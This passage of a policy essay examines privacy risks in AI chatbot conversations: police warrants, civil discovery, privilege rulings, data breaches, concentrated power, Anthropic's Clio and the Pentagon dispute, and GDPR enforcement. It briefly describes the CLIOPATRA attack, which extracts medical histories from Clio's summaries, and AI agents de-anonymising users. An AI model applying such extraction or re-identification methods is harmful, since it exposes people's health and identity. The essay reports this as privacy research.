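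Requiring a warrant would also leave open the harder question of whether police may search many people's records to find one suspect. With an ordinary warrant, the police show a judge why they suspect the person whose records they want. In the sertraline example, they could show only that one of 300 people might be a murderer, and they would learn something about the health of the other 299. Chatrie's lawyers likened such a search to the general warrants that the Fourth Amendment was written to prevent. The government replied that a warrant is specific enough if the police have good reason to think the database contains evidence of the crime. Until courts settle the question, users' protection depends largely on whether companies object. OpenAI's policy requires a demand to identify the account unambiguously, which a search by prompt does not do. EFF wants operators to promise to fight bulk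 demands in court, warn users before complying and publish how many demands they receive.

### How Google stopped being able to answer

Moving location records off its servers was a more effective response for Google than going to court. Until July 2025 it kept every user's Location History in one central store, which is why it could search the records of hundreds of millions of people for those who had been near a credit union. The records are now kept on users' own devices, and Google told the Supreme Court that it can therefore no longer answer geofence warrants for this data.

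The police can still get a warrant for a particular person's phone and look at the record there. They can no longer run a reverse search, in which they start with a place and Google identifies the people who were there, because there is no longer a central collection to search. This deprives the police of a useful tool. The Midlothian robbery might have gone unsolved without the data, although the Court noted some uncertainty about how often geofence warrants work.

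The change covers only Google's location records. NC Criminal Law observes that many other apps, including Starbucks's, still collect such data, and the police can serve warrants on those companies instead. Nothing obliged Google to make the change when it did, and it had complied with geofence warrants for about nine years before that.

An AI operator would find it harder to do the same. A phone can store its own location history, but the largest language models run on the operator's machines, so a prompt has to reach a server before the model can answer it. The operator could still erase the log soon afterwards or keep the history only on the user's device. Sealed processing goes further by preventing the operator from reading the conversation even while the model answers. Any of these would leave less for the police to demand, but would also make it harder for a company to notice someone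 planning something like what happened in Tumbler Ridge.

### When conversations become evidence in a lawsuit

In a civil case the two sides must usually give each other relevant documents before trial, a process American lawyers call discovery. The test for discovery is much easier to meet than the one for a warrant. The material must be relevant to the dispute and the burden of producing it must be proportionate, but nobody has to suspect a crime.

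The largest known disclosure of chatbot conversations came from an ongoing copyright lawsuit by The New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduces their articles. From May to September 2025, the court required OpenAI to keep conversations it would otherwise have erased, including ones users had deleted. Christakis reports that in December 2025 the court ordered the company to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million conversations, and that within three months the publishers had demanded more than 100 million.

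Almost none of the people who wrote these conversations had anything to do with the dispute. They are partly protected because OpenAI removes identifying details before handing over the logs, and the lawyers may use the logs only for the case. The lawyers have no reason to look for the author of a question about sertraline, and a court could punish them if they did. But Wen and Li's experiments suggest that a determined reader could still identify some people from the jobs, places and events they describe.

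The publishers also have a fair argument, because if OpenAI alone could examine the logs, it would control the main evidence of whether it had broken the law. The sample of 20 million chats is large partly because copied articles may be rare, and a small sample might contain too few to measure. The court could have accepted OpenAI's proposal to search the logs itself and produce only the chats that mentioned the publishers' work. That would have exposed fewer uninvolved users, but the publishers would have had to trust their opponent's search.

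Access is a sharper issue in the lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge because they concern what ChatGPT itself said. Survivors, families and the government of British Columbia accuse OpenAI of negligence. When the province announced its suit in September 2026, its attorney general said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Another Canadian Press story, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026), reports that the company is also fighting a demand by the province's privacy commissioner for documents.

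On 3 December Corley ordered that most of the shooter's conversations be made public on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had cited Canadian privacy law and the continuing police investigation, but the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Corley also noted that in more than a month nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. OpenAI was defending a dead user's privacy in a case where the same records might show its own product at fault. This does not make its privacy argument wrong, but it gives a judge good reason to examine the argument closely.

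### Whether a chatbot can keep a legal secret

American law protects some confidences from discovery. A client's request for legal advice from a lawyer is privileged, so the other side cannot demand it. A separate rule protects work product, or material people prepare for a lawsuit. Neither rule was written with chatbots in mind, and in February 2026 two courts reached different results.

Bradley Heppner, a former chief executive charged with securities fraud, used Claude to analyse his legal position and draft possible defences. The government found 31 of the resulting documents on his devices. According to *The Bot in the Witness Box*, a summary by the law firm Lowndes, Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal court in Manhattan refused to protect them. He ruled that they were not privileged because Claude is not a lawyer and Heppner could not expect confidentiality, since the terms for consumer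 accounts allowed Anthropic to review what he typed or train on it. Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. They were also not work product, because his lawyers had not directed him to make them.

Rakoff's argument about confidentiality is too broad. Email providers also reserve the right to scan messages, and nobody thinks a client loses the privilege by writing to a lawyer through Gmail. The argument also fits poorly with *Chatrie*, where the Supreme Court later declined to treat using an app as giving up one's privacy, although that case concerned the police and not privilege. Rakoff did not need the argument, because the privilege covers advice from lawyers and Claude is not a lawyer.

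In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan protected a woman's use of ChatGPT in her employment case. She was representing herself, so she was preparing the case as a lawyer otherwise would. The judge regarded ChatGPT as a tool and not a person, and a litigant normally loses work-product protection only by showing the material to an opponent or making it likely that an opponent will see it. The two rulings conflict less than they first appear to, because Heppner had lawyers and acted without them. Still, it is hard to explain why someone who can afford a lawyer should have less protection for private notes than someone who can't, and Christakis considers the question unsettled.

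Neither ruling creates a privilege specifically for conversations with chatbots. Altman has argued for one like the privilege between patients and doctors. The comparison has some merit, given what people tell these systems. But doctors owe their patients confidentiality in return and cannot use what they hear to sell advertising. A broad privilege might also have kept the Tumbler Ridge families from learning what ChatGPT told the shooter.

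For most people, a private dispute is the more likely danger. If the woman and her husband divorce in an American court, his lawyer may not need to approach OpenAI, because he can ask her for any conversations relevant to money or the children, much as lawyers already ask for text messages. Once she expects the case, she is generally not allowed to delete them. Courts have usually read the Stored Communications Act as preventing private litigants from getting messages directly from a provider, but that protection too would weaken if other judges shared Corley's doubt about whether the Act covers ChatGPT. Christakis finds that European court procedure can reach an ordinary person's conversations in the same way.

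### Breaches and accidental exposure

Outsiders can obtain conversations without meeting any legal standard if they find a weakness in a company's security, and in several of the known cases the weakness was very simple. In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It held more than a million lines of logs, including the text of chats and secret keys to DeepSeek's systems. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. The number of log lines does not show how many conversations or users were exposed, and nobody outside the company knows whether anyone else copied the data before the database was closed.

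Software faults can also expose one customer's records to another. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of strangers' conversations. A title such as "Divorce and tenancy rights" reveals a good deal even if the chat stays hidden. OpenAI said the bug might also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

Some users published their own conversations without realising it. ChatGPT let people create a link to share a chat, with a box to tick if they wanted search engines to find it. In July 2025 Fast Company reported that Google was listing nearly 4,500 of these chats, some with intimate details, and OpenAI withdrew the option within days. Many of the users who ticked the box had probably not understood what it meant. In August 2025 Forbes found that search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations,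 because pressing the share button put each one on a public web page. Grok's design was much more clearly at fault, since it gave users no box to tick and no warning.

Smaller companies that resell access to the large models add another weak point. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that an app called Chat & Ask AI had left its database open through a common configuration mistake. The researcher who found it said he could reach about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. If his figures are even roughly right, this exposure was far larger than DeepSeek's. The app passed its users' questions to models from companies such as OpenAI and Google but kept its own copies, which those companies' security could not protect.

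An attacker may not need to break into the operator's systems to read conversations. In 2023 the security firm Group-IB counted 101,134 devices that held saved ChatGPT logins and were infected with password-stealing software. Anyone who buys such a login can open the account and read its history. A stolen login is more valuable if the assistant is connected to the owner's email, since it may also give access to the inbox. Trackers on chatbot websites have leaked conversation titles and links without any attack.

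These incidents are hard to add together because one is counted in log lines, another in web pages and another in messages, and a company that discovers a breach may not know what the intruder took. Outsiders also tend to find the easy cases, such as an open database, while skilled thieves have every reason to leave no trace. The public record shows that exposures happen regularly, but it gives no reliable estimate of how often they happen or how many people they affect.

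Laws that make companies report breaches help people change their passwords and watch their bank accounts. They help much less when a conversation leaks, because the woman cannot change the fact that she took sertraline or asked about a divorce. Christakis argues that the first question is how much a company keeps, and in what form, before anything goes wrong. A breach of an app that erased chats after 30 days would have exposed at most about a month of them.

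## Whether knowing everyone in depth concentrates power

A warrant, a lawsuit or a stolen login usually exposes one person or a limited group. Some critics worry more about what somebody could do with everyone's records at once. Their argument has four premises:

1. One operator holds intimate records on a large share of the population.
2. AI makes it affordable to read all of them.
3. Whoever controls the operator, or can command it, can act on chosen individuals.
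4. Those individuals cannot tell that this is happening and cannot easily leave.

If all four are true, a few people could watch and pressure a great many others. The need for labour used to limit this kind of power, because a secret police force that could open anybody's letters still had to pay people to read them.

### How much one operator knows

ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are about 15% of the world's population, or about 10% if a third of the count is duplicates. Many never tell it anything intimate, but if one in ten did, OpenAI would hold sensitive details about 80 to 120 million people.

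In *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, considers an assistant that has seen a user's work emails, blood tests and household budget. Bogen asks what would stop it from using all of them when it negotiates with a life insurance company on the user's behalf.

Competition among operators limits what each one knows about a person only if she divides her questions among them, for example by using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The woman with the sertraline question told a single assistant about her health, her lease and her marriage, so one company has a record of all three. A government with authority over several operators could also demand data from each of them. Anthropic (2026) itself describes data on real-world AI use as "concentrated in a handful of labs".

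Data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, already hold much of the information critics worry about. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, notes in his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the US government can buy records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A broker's file might show that the woman visited a solicitor twice in September, while her conversations with an assistant reveal the reason. Assistants therefore deepen an existing problem, and the premise is more accurate if it refers to a handful of companies instead of one.

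### What it costs to read a million people

Lermen and colleagues paid $1 to $4 for each attempt to identify an account's owner. At that price, a million profiles would cost $1 million to $4 million.

They estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work. If the investigator takes three hours and charges $50 an hour, each profile costs $150 and a million cost $150 million, roughly 40 to 150 times as much as with the software. A million profiles would take three million hours, or a year's work for about 1,500 people. An organisation would struggle to hire that many investigators quietly, and any of them might refuse or talk to a journalist.

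The $1 to $4 covers the software's work, but not obtaining the data, storing it, paying engineers or checking for mistakes. If the agent did as well on a million people as it did on the 338 in the experiment, it would name about 669,000 correctly and 74,000 wrongly. Someone who didn't mind accusing the wrong people could skip the checks. For anyone else, spending one hour at $50 to check each of the 743,000 names would cost about $37 million, far more than the search itself.

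The researchers also worked from public posts, not an operator's logs. An operator already knows whose account it is looking at, so it needs no web search, but it has much more text to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes Anthropic's system for summarising how people use Claude, is a better guide to the cost of reading that text. The researchers estimated that processing 100,000 conversations with Clio cost $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. At that rate, processing 1,000 conversations from each of a million people would cost about $488,000. A detailed dossier on each person would cost more than the short summaries Clio writes.

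Even including the checking, these sums are small for a government or a large technology company. The cost premise is the best supported of the four.

### What Clio lets an operator see

Clio is a useful example because Anthropic designed it to protect privacy. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. The system then groups similar summaries and discards groups from too few accounts or conversations. Another model writes a title and description for each remaining group, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information. Staff might see that many people want help with divorce and tenancy, but would not see the woman's question.

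Using Clio is much better for users than letting staff browse their chats. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in Clio's final groups. On almost 20,000 invented conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

The protections are imperfect, though. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack on a local copy of the system that held invented medical chats. An attacker who already knew a person's age, gender and one symptom could extract the medical history from up to 65% of the chats, with almost no false answers. Anthropic acknowledged the risk but questioned how feasible the attack would be in practice. Its outside auditors could not re-identify anyone, although Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker. The attack takes effort for each target, so it is more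 useful against particular people than for monitoring a population.

Even when Clio works as intended, it gives Anthropic a view of society that few others have. It showed, for example, that conversations in Japanese dealt with elder care unusually often. The same method could show an operator, before any official statistics did, that people in one industry had started to worry about redundancies.

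Anthropic has begun to share this view with outside researchers. In the spring of 2026 it let researchers at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR run their own studies with the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, on about 250,000 conversations each. The researchers never saw the conversations, and they are free to publish results that embarrass the company. But Anthropic chose who took part, and its staff reviewed every group of conversations before passing on the results.

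Clio has a second mode for safety investigations. Tamkin and colleagues explain that runs in this mode skip the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and that staff can link the results to individual accounts. Anthropic's promise on a help page never to analyse "any specific individual or customer's behavior" therefore applies only to the research mode. Before the 2024 US elections, the company used Claude to pick out conversations about American politics and voting, grouped them with Clio and examined the suspicious groups. It removed some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material in breach of its rules.

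Election abuse is a good reason to search conversations, and Clio's safety mode has caught spammers whose individual chats looked harmless. But an operator could find everyone planning a protest in much the same way, by changing the description of what to look for. Anthropic lets only a small number of authorised staff see the results and does not ban accounts automatically based on Clio's groups. These rules are sensible, but the company's management could change them, and a government might try to make it do so.

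### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US Defense Department put this kind of pressure on Anthropic, although the dispute was over how the department could use Claude, not access to users' conversations. Anthropic's contracts did not cover mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department said it would deal only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". Amodei refused on 26 February, arguing that some mass surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with AI, which can turn scattered records into "a comprehensive picture of any person's life".

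The argument about legality has some support. Samir Jain, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Fortune (2026) that an agency could buy large amounts of data, have AI analyse it and "in effect" carry out mass surveillance without breaking any current law.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company says this has cost it billions of dollars in business. The courts have since split:

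- In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one designation. She found that the government wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, as Huamani (2026), in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, reports. Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, notes that she left open whether a company's choice of permitted uses is itself protected speech.
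- In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that an overly restricted model would shut down during a military operation.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree.

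OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first move against Anthropic. OpenAI also opposes mass domestic surveillance, but its original contract mentioned only "private information", so it did not rule out data from brokers, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out an amendment of 2 March that forbids "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with purchased data. EFF and Tech Policy Press both object to the word "deliberate", because agencies often gather information about Americans while looking for something else.

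OpenAI says it can enforce the contract with its own classifiers and security-cleared staff, and can end the agreement if the government breaks it. Doing either would mean confronting a customer that had just blacklisted OpenAI's main rival. Even if every leading company refused, an agency could still use a model that anyone can download, such as Llama 3.3.

Some people will find it just as troubling that a company can decide what an elected government may do. Americans did not vote for Anthropic, and its refusal was also an exercise of concentrated power. A law passed by Congress would be a more legitimate limit than either company's contract, and it would also bind agencies that use other software.

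### Linked databases and subpoenas

The federal government has also been combining records it already holds. Privacy Security Academy's *Data DOGE Danger* (2026) lists the executive orders involved, including "Eliminating Information Silos" (March 2025), which promotes sharing and consolidating records across agencies. The best-known result is an expanded version of SAVE, a Homeland Security system for checking immigration status. Officials added Social Security data and records on natural-born citizens so that states could check their voter rolls. The League of Women Voters, which led a lawsuit against the department, says the wider goal is a linked system for investigating millions of Americans from one place.

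In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan found that the expansion violated several laws, Zeale reports. One was the Privacy Act of 1974, which grew partly out of the alarm over the National Data Center. She ordered the department to stop the expanded voter checks (The Washington Times, 2026). In September the Supreme Court allowed the government to use the system again (Joffe-Block, 2026, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*).

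In its application to the Supreme Court, DHS (2026) argued that sharing Social Security data within the government causes no injury that courts recognise. It added that SAVE never reports that a person is not a citizen, at most that it cannot confirm citizenship. That distinction would not help an eligible voter whom a state removed from the rolls because of inaccurate data, which Sooknanan found had happened.

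SAVE is also evidence that profiles can give someone considerable power even when they are unreliable. Errors make a system worse at finding the right people, but an official can still act on a wrong record, and the person it describes has to get it corrected.

Tax records have stronger legal protection, but they were not kept separate either. Another federal judge found that the tax authority had broken the law "approximately 42,695 times" by sharing taxpayers' information with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), according to Market Realist, citing the Washington Post.

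Most of the evidence that officials have singled people out for their opinions comes from social networks. *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that Reddit resisted four grand jury subpoenas in the first half of 2026 for data about users who had posted about ICE. Prosecutors withdrew the demands or did not pursue them. Homeland Security also sought information about critics from companies including Google, Meta and Discord, and in some cases the companies handed it over without a judge's order.

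Homeland Security has issued more than 185,000 subpoenas without judicial oversight since January 2025. That total covers every kind of investigation, so it does not show how many were aimed at critics. A subpoena for a chatbot user's data would normally reveal the name on the account but not the conversations.

These cases support the premise that those in charge can act on chosen individuals, though none involved chatbot conversations. The law does restrain officials. Judges ruled against them over Anthropic, SAVE and the tax records, and Reddit's users kept their anonymity. But the rulings came after the government had acted, and higher courts sided with it in two of the disputes.

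### Whether people would notice, and whether they could leave

The public knows about the four Reddit subpoenas partly because Reddit chose to report them. Chatbot users usually cannot check whether anyone has read their conversations. They would have even more trouble noticing that an assistant treated them differently, because they never see what it tells other people.

Outside researchers could compare the answers that different people receive, but they need access. Bogen recalls that in 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of several researchers who were studying personalised advertising and misinformation. Facebook said the researchers had violated users' privacy, but the researchers and regulators disputed this. Anthropic's pilot is more open, but its tool reports only totals, so it could not reveal that an operator had singled out one person.

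Large abuses are harder to hide because they involve staff, contracts and sometimes courts. For example, the dispute over domestic surveillance became public because Anthropic objected. So the claim that people cannot detect selective treatment is largely true of individual users, but much less true of journalists, judges and insiders.

The claim that people cannot leave is weaker. Anyone can open an account with a rival assistant in a few minutes. Bogen argues that companies want memory partly because language models are otherwise "quite interchangeable", so a user who switches would lose the context that made the old assistant helpful. A right to transfer that context would make switching easier. For now, losing it is an inconvenience most people could bear, though it may be a serious one for someone who relies on the assistant during a long illness.

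Many users also stay because they like being known, so not everyone who stays is trapped. Bogen admits that her life would be easier if an AI model had her past work, her calendar, her texts and the contents of her fridge. But when a user leaves, the first operator still has their records until it deletes them, and moving to a second operator creates another file. People cannot remove themselves from Social Security or tax records.

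### Self-censorship

People who think someone may be watching can change their behaviour even if nobody ever acts on their records. The best-known evidence dates from June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much internet traffic the agency monitored.

Jonathon Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Traffic fell abruptly after Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations about US government surveillance, and the longer-term trend turned downwards. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, compared Google searches for 282 terms in 11 countries before and after the revelations. People became less likely to search for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, searches for personally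 sensitive terms also fell.

Both studies compare behaviour before and after one event, so other news may explain part of the change. Marthews and Tucker's study is more convincing because they compared sensitive terms with harmless ones over the same months. Neither study covers chatbots. Chatbot use has grown enormously despite years of publicity about privacy, so fear has clearly not kept most people away, but it may still affect what they ask.

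The finding about personal terms matters most for assistants. If the woman had expected her husband's lawyer to read her question about wine and sertraline, she might not have asked it, and might have gone on drinking. An operator would have trouble measuring this kind of harm because its logs contain only the questions people were willing to ask.

### What remains of the argument

The premise about cost needs almost no change. The premise about acting on individuals also holds, though the evidence comes from government databases and social networks. The claim about a single operator should instead be about a handful of companies, and the claim that people cannot leave is mostly false for now.

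The argument does not depend on that last claim, because an operator could misuse the records even of people who were free to leave, if they had no reason to suspect it. Critics can therefore reasonably say that these platforms make concentrated power possible, but not that operators already exercise it over everyone they know about. Software has removed the need for 1,500 willing investigators, so much more now depends on who is allowed to keep, link and search the records.

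## What data protection law requires of these platforms

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on who may keep, link and search such records. It took effect in 2018 and has no special rules for chatbots, so regulators apply its general principles to them. Suppose the woman lives in France, and ChatGPT stores the note "User takes sertraline" when she asks about wine in February.

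### One remembered fact under the GDPR

OpenAI needs a lawful basis for each thing it does with the note. Three of the six bases in the regulation could apply: the woman's consent, the need to perform a contract with her, or a legitimate interest of the company that her interests do not outweigh. Answering her question is plainly part of the contract, but storing the note is harder to justify that way because ChatGPT could have answered without it. OpenAI might instead claim a legitimate interest in giving better answers later, as it has for training its models.

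The GDPR bans processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies, and neither contracts nor legitimate interests are among them. The only realistic exception for a general assistant is explicit consent. A user who types "remember that I take sertraline" has arguably given it, but in the donated files ChatGPT had created about 95% of the notes without being asked. A memory setting that is on by default looks like a poor substitute for explicit consent, although this seems untested in court.

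OpenAI could not easily reply that the note is only a guess. In its *Lindenapotheke* ruling of October 2024, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even if the medicines were only probably for the customer. By that reasoning, the note would count as health data even if the woman had been asking for her sister.

An operator must also say why it collects data and may not later use them for an incompatible purpose. If the stated purpose is to give good answers, that covers leaving the wine out of a birthday menu but not choosing an advertisement for a sleeping aid. The related principle of data minimisation limits the operator to the data it needs for its stated purpose. The Court of Justice applied this principle in another ruling of October 2024, in a case brought by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. It held that Meta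 could not target advertising using all the data it had collected, without limits on time or type of data. An assistant that searched years of conversations to pick an ad would face the same objection.

The woman also has the right to ask for a copy of her data, to have mistakes corrected and, in most cases, to have the data erased. Loomba and Leong (2026) point out in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* that these rights are much easier to apply to saved memories than to a model's weights. They also treat a wrong guess in a memory as a legal problem, because the GDPR requires the operator to keep personal data accurate.

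An operator must normally answer these requests within a month, so the fact that Jarin and colleagues could recover deleted facts after 48 hours does not prove a breach. It would be hard to defend if the facts were still recoverable after five or six weeks.

The GDPR permits profiling, but anyone can stop an operator from profiling them for direct marketing, without giving a reason. Stricter rules apply when software alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing a loan. The person can usually demand that a human reconsider. Choosing an ad will rarely be serious enough, but rejecting someone for life insurance because of a score computed from their chats would be. Under the Court of Justice's 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the company that computed the score may be responsible for the decision if the insurer relied heavily on it.

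### When a trained model contains personal data

If OpenAI trained a later model on the February chat, deleting the note would not change that model. Any rights the woman has over the model's weights depend on whether they contain personal data. Ireland's Data Protection Commission put this question to the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national regulators, and the Board answered in December 2024 with Opinion 28/2024.

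The Board rejected the idea that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. A regulator should accept that it is anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

- that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training data from the model
- that the model would reveal such data in reply to a query, whether or not the person asking wanted it

The regulator has to consider every method anyone is reasonably likely to use, including ones the operator never intended. A later model that had memorised the woman's chat and could be made to repeat it with her name would fail the test. If thorough attempts to extract training data all failed, the operator could argue that the GDPR no longer applied to the weights, although it would still apply to the log and the training.

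Hamburg's data protection authority had taken a different view in July 2024, arguing that large language models store no personal data because they contain only numerical relationships between fragments of words. The Board's test is more convincing, because if those numbers reliably produce the sentence about sertraline, the woman is no better off than if the model had stored the sentence.

The test is hard to apply, however, because the Board gave no figure for how unlikely extraction must be, and nobody can rule out better attacks in future. Operators must document how they filtered the training data and tested the model. If an operator trained a model unlawfully and it still contains personal data, a regulator can in the worst case order the operator to delete the model. If the model is anonymous, its later use falls outside the GDPR even if the training was unlawful. This gives operators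 a good reason to prevent memorisation, but it also means that an operator that illegally trained on people's chats might be fined and still keep the model.

### Combining data from several services

Some companies learn more by combining records than by collecting new ones. In 2019 Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' account data with data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites unless the users agreed. Facebook, now Meta, challenged the order, and the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the main legal questions in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* in July 2023.

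The court held that a competition authority may consider breaches of the GDPR when deciding whether a company has abused a dominant position, as long as it consults the data protection regulators. It also rejected Meta's main justifications for the practice. A contract justifies the processing only if the service cannot work without it, so the convenience of personalised content is not enough. People who use a free social network also do not reasonably expect it to process their data for personalised ads without their consent. Meta could still ask for consent, but users had to be able to refuse and keep an equivalent service, if necessary for a fee.

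The Digital Markets Act is an EU law that applies to very large platform companies the European Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". Article 5(2) bans them from combining personal data from a core service, such as a search engine, with data from their other services unless the user is given a specific choice and consents. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million because it had made users choose between paying and letting it combine their data, without offering an equivalent free service that used less of their data.

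Google is a gatekeeper and its search engine is a core service, so it needs the woman's consent before it adds her search history to the data Gemini holds about her. The Commission did not name OpenAI as a gatekeeper in 2023, and designating it would not solve her problem, because OpenAI can build a broad profile of her without combining data from different services. The rule works much better against companies that gather fragments through many services than against a single service to which people explain everything.

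### Taking a memory to a rival

The GDPR's right to data portability lets people obtain their data in a format that software can read, and have it sent directly to a competitor where technically feasible. The right covers only data that the person provided, and applies only if the operator relies on consent or a contract to process it. Under the regulators' guidelines, a record of someone's activity counts as provided, but the conclusions a company draws from it do not. A user's chat log therefore qualifies, but a note that the user seems anxious about money may not, even though the user can see it by requesting a copy of their data.

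She can move most of her ChatGPT memory without relying on the law. The notes are short sentences in plain language, so she can ask ChatGPT to write them out and paste the answer into Claude, which accepts such imports. The list may be incomplete, and she should check it for mistakes before a second company stores them. But if a few minutes of copying can recover most of the context, memory does less to keep users on one platform than some critics fear.

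### What regulators have done

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act against ChatGPT. In March 2023, after the bug that showed users the titles of strangers' chats, it temporarily banned the service from processing Italians' data. Within weeks OpenAI added a privacy notice, a way to opt out of training and an age check. In November 2024 the Garante fined the company €15 million. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had started training without first identifying a lawful basis and had failed to report the bug to the Garante.

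On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI, without examining whether the company had broken the law. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company whose only EU establishment is in one country answers mainly to that country's regulator. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings and more than eight months before the fine. The Garante had referred the ongoing infringements to the Irish authority and kept those it considered finished. Judge Damiana Colla held that it should have transferred the whole case.

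The judge had a reasonable basis for this, because the European Data Protection Board told regulators in a 2019 opinion to transfer pending cases when a company sets up in the EU. But *Establish, Then Escape?*, a critique of the ruling, doubts that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before the subsidiary existed. If Ireland can't, no authority could punish that conduct. About a dozen authorities are investigating DeepSeek, which has no EU establishment. On the court's reasoning, the company could end every pending case by setting one up a month before the first fine. The critique suggests that the Court of Justice may have to settle the matter.

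According to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the Italian fine was the only final GDPR decision in Europe about the period when ChatGPT was launched. In the same month, a Luxembourg court annulled a much larger fine of €746 million against Amazon over targeted advertising. The court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the law but found that the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

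Some fines on smaller chatbot companies have been modest. In July 2026 the Garante fined the operator of Character.AI €158,000, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI*. The service lets people talk to invented characters, and the Garante found shortcomings in its privacy notice and protection of children, as well as a late data protection impact assessment. Ireland's privacy regulator, which now leads supervision of OpenAI, imposes large penalties. It fined Google €403 million in September, as Euronews' *Irlanda, autorità per privacy sanziona Google per 403 milioni di euro* (2026) reports.

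Regulators have achieved more by intervening early. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts. Meta resumed almost a year later with clearer notices, an easier way to object and filters on what the models could reveal. In August 2024 the authority went to court to stop X from using Europeans' posts to train Grok, and X agreed to stop permanently. At the start of 2025 the Garante restricted DeepSeek's use of Italian users' data, the first measure listed in its account of the year (Garante Privacy, 2026). These measures changed companies' behaviour, but they are much weaker precedents than decisions upheld on appeal.

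As of early December 2026, no European regulator appears to have published a decision on an AI assistant's memory or on ads in ChatGPT. The ads are very recent, but regulators have had time to look at memory, which is much older.

### The Digital Omnibus

The rules may change before many of these questions reach a court. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The European Parliament has yet to agree its own, so negotiations on a final text cannot start. For now the existing GDPR applies in full.

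The member states rejected one of the Commission's most controversial ideas, which was to narrow the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that under the Commission's version, data could have fallen outside the GDPR even if somebody could use them to identify a person. Keeping the old definition matters a good deal for logs without names, because AI agents can often work out who wrote an unsigned conversation.

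But the member states want to make it easier to train AI on personal data, including sensitive data with safeguards. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, calls this "digital expropriation". In *AI* (2026), noyb reads the new Article 88bis as a presumption that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's privacy, even for old chats and for people who were never its customers. It also describes the processing as automatically lawful, which goes a bit too far, since by its own account people would keep a right to object in specific cases, though the woman would have to know about the training to use it. Companies must now justify the claim that their interest outweighs people's privacy, so presuming that it does would still be a large change.

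Supporters reply that companies need a clear answer. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that the AI provisions settle questions the European Data Protection Board had deliberately left open. This concern is reasonable, because an operator cannot tell in advance from Opinion 28/2024 whether its training is lawful. But lawmakers could also provide certainty with a stricter rule, such as requiring consent before anyone trains on private conversations.

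Parliament does not seem close to a decision. In October, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) described its camps as far apart, and members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on privacy. Parliament's talks paused in December because of a split within its largest group, the centre-right EPP, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an update from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv, which supports simplification.

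### The United States

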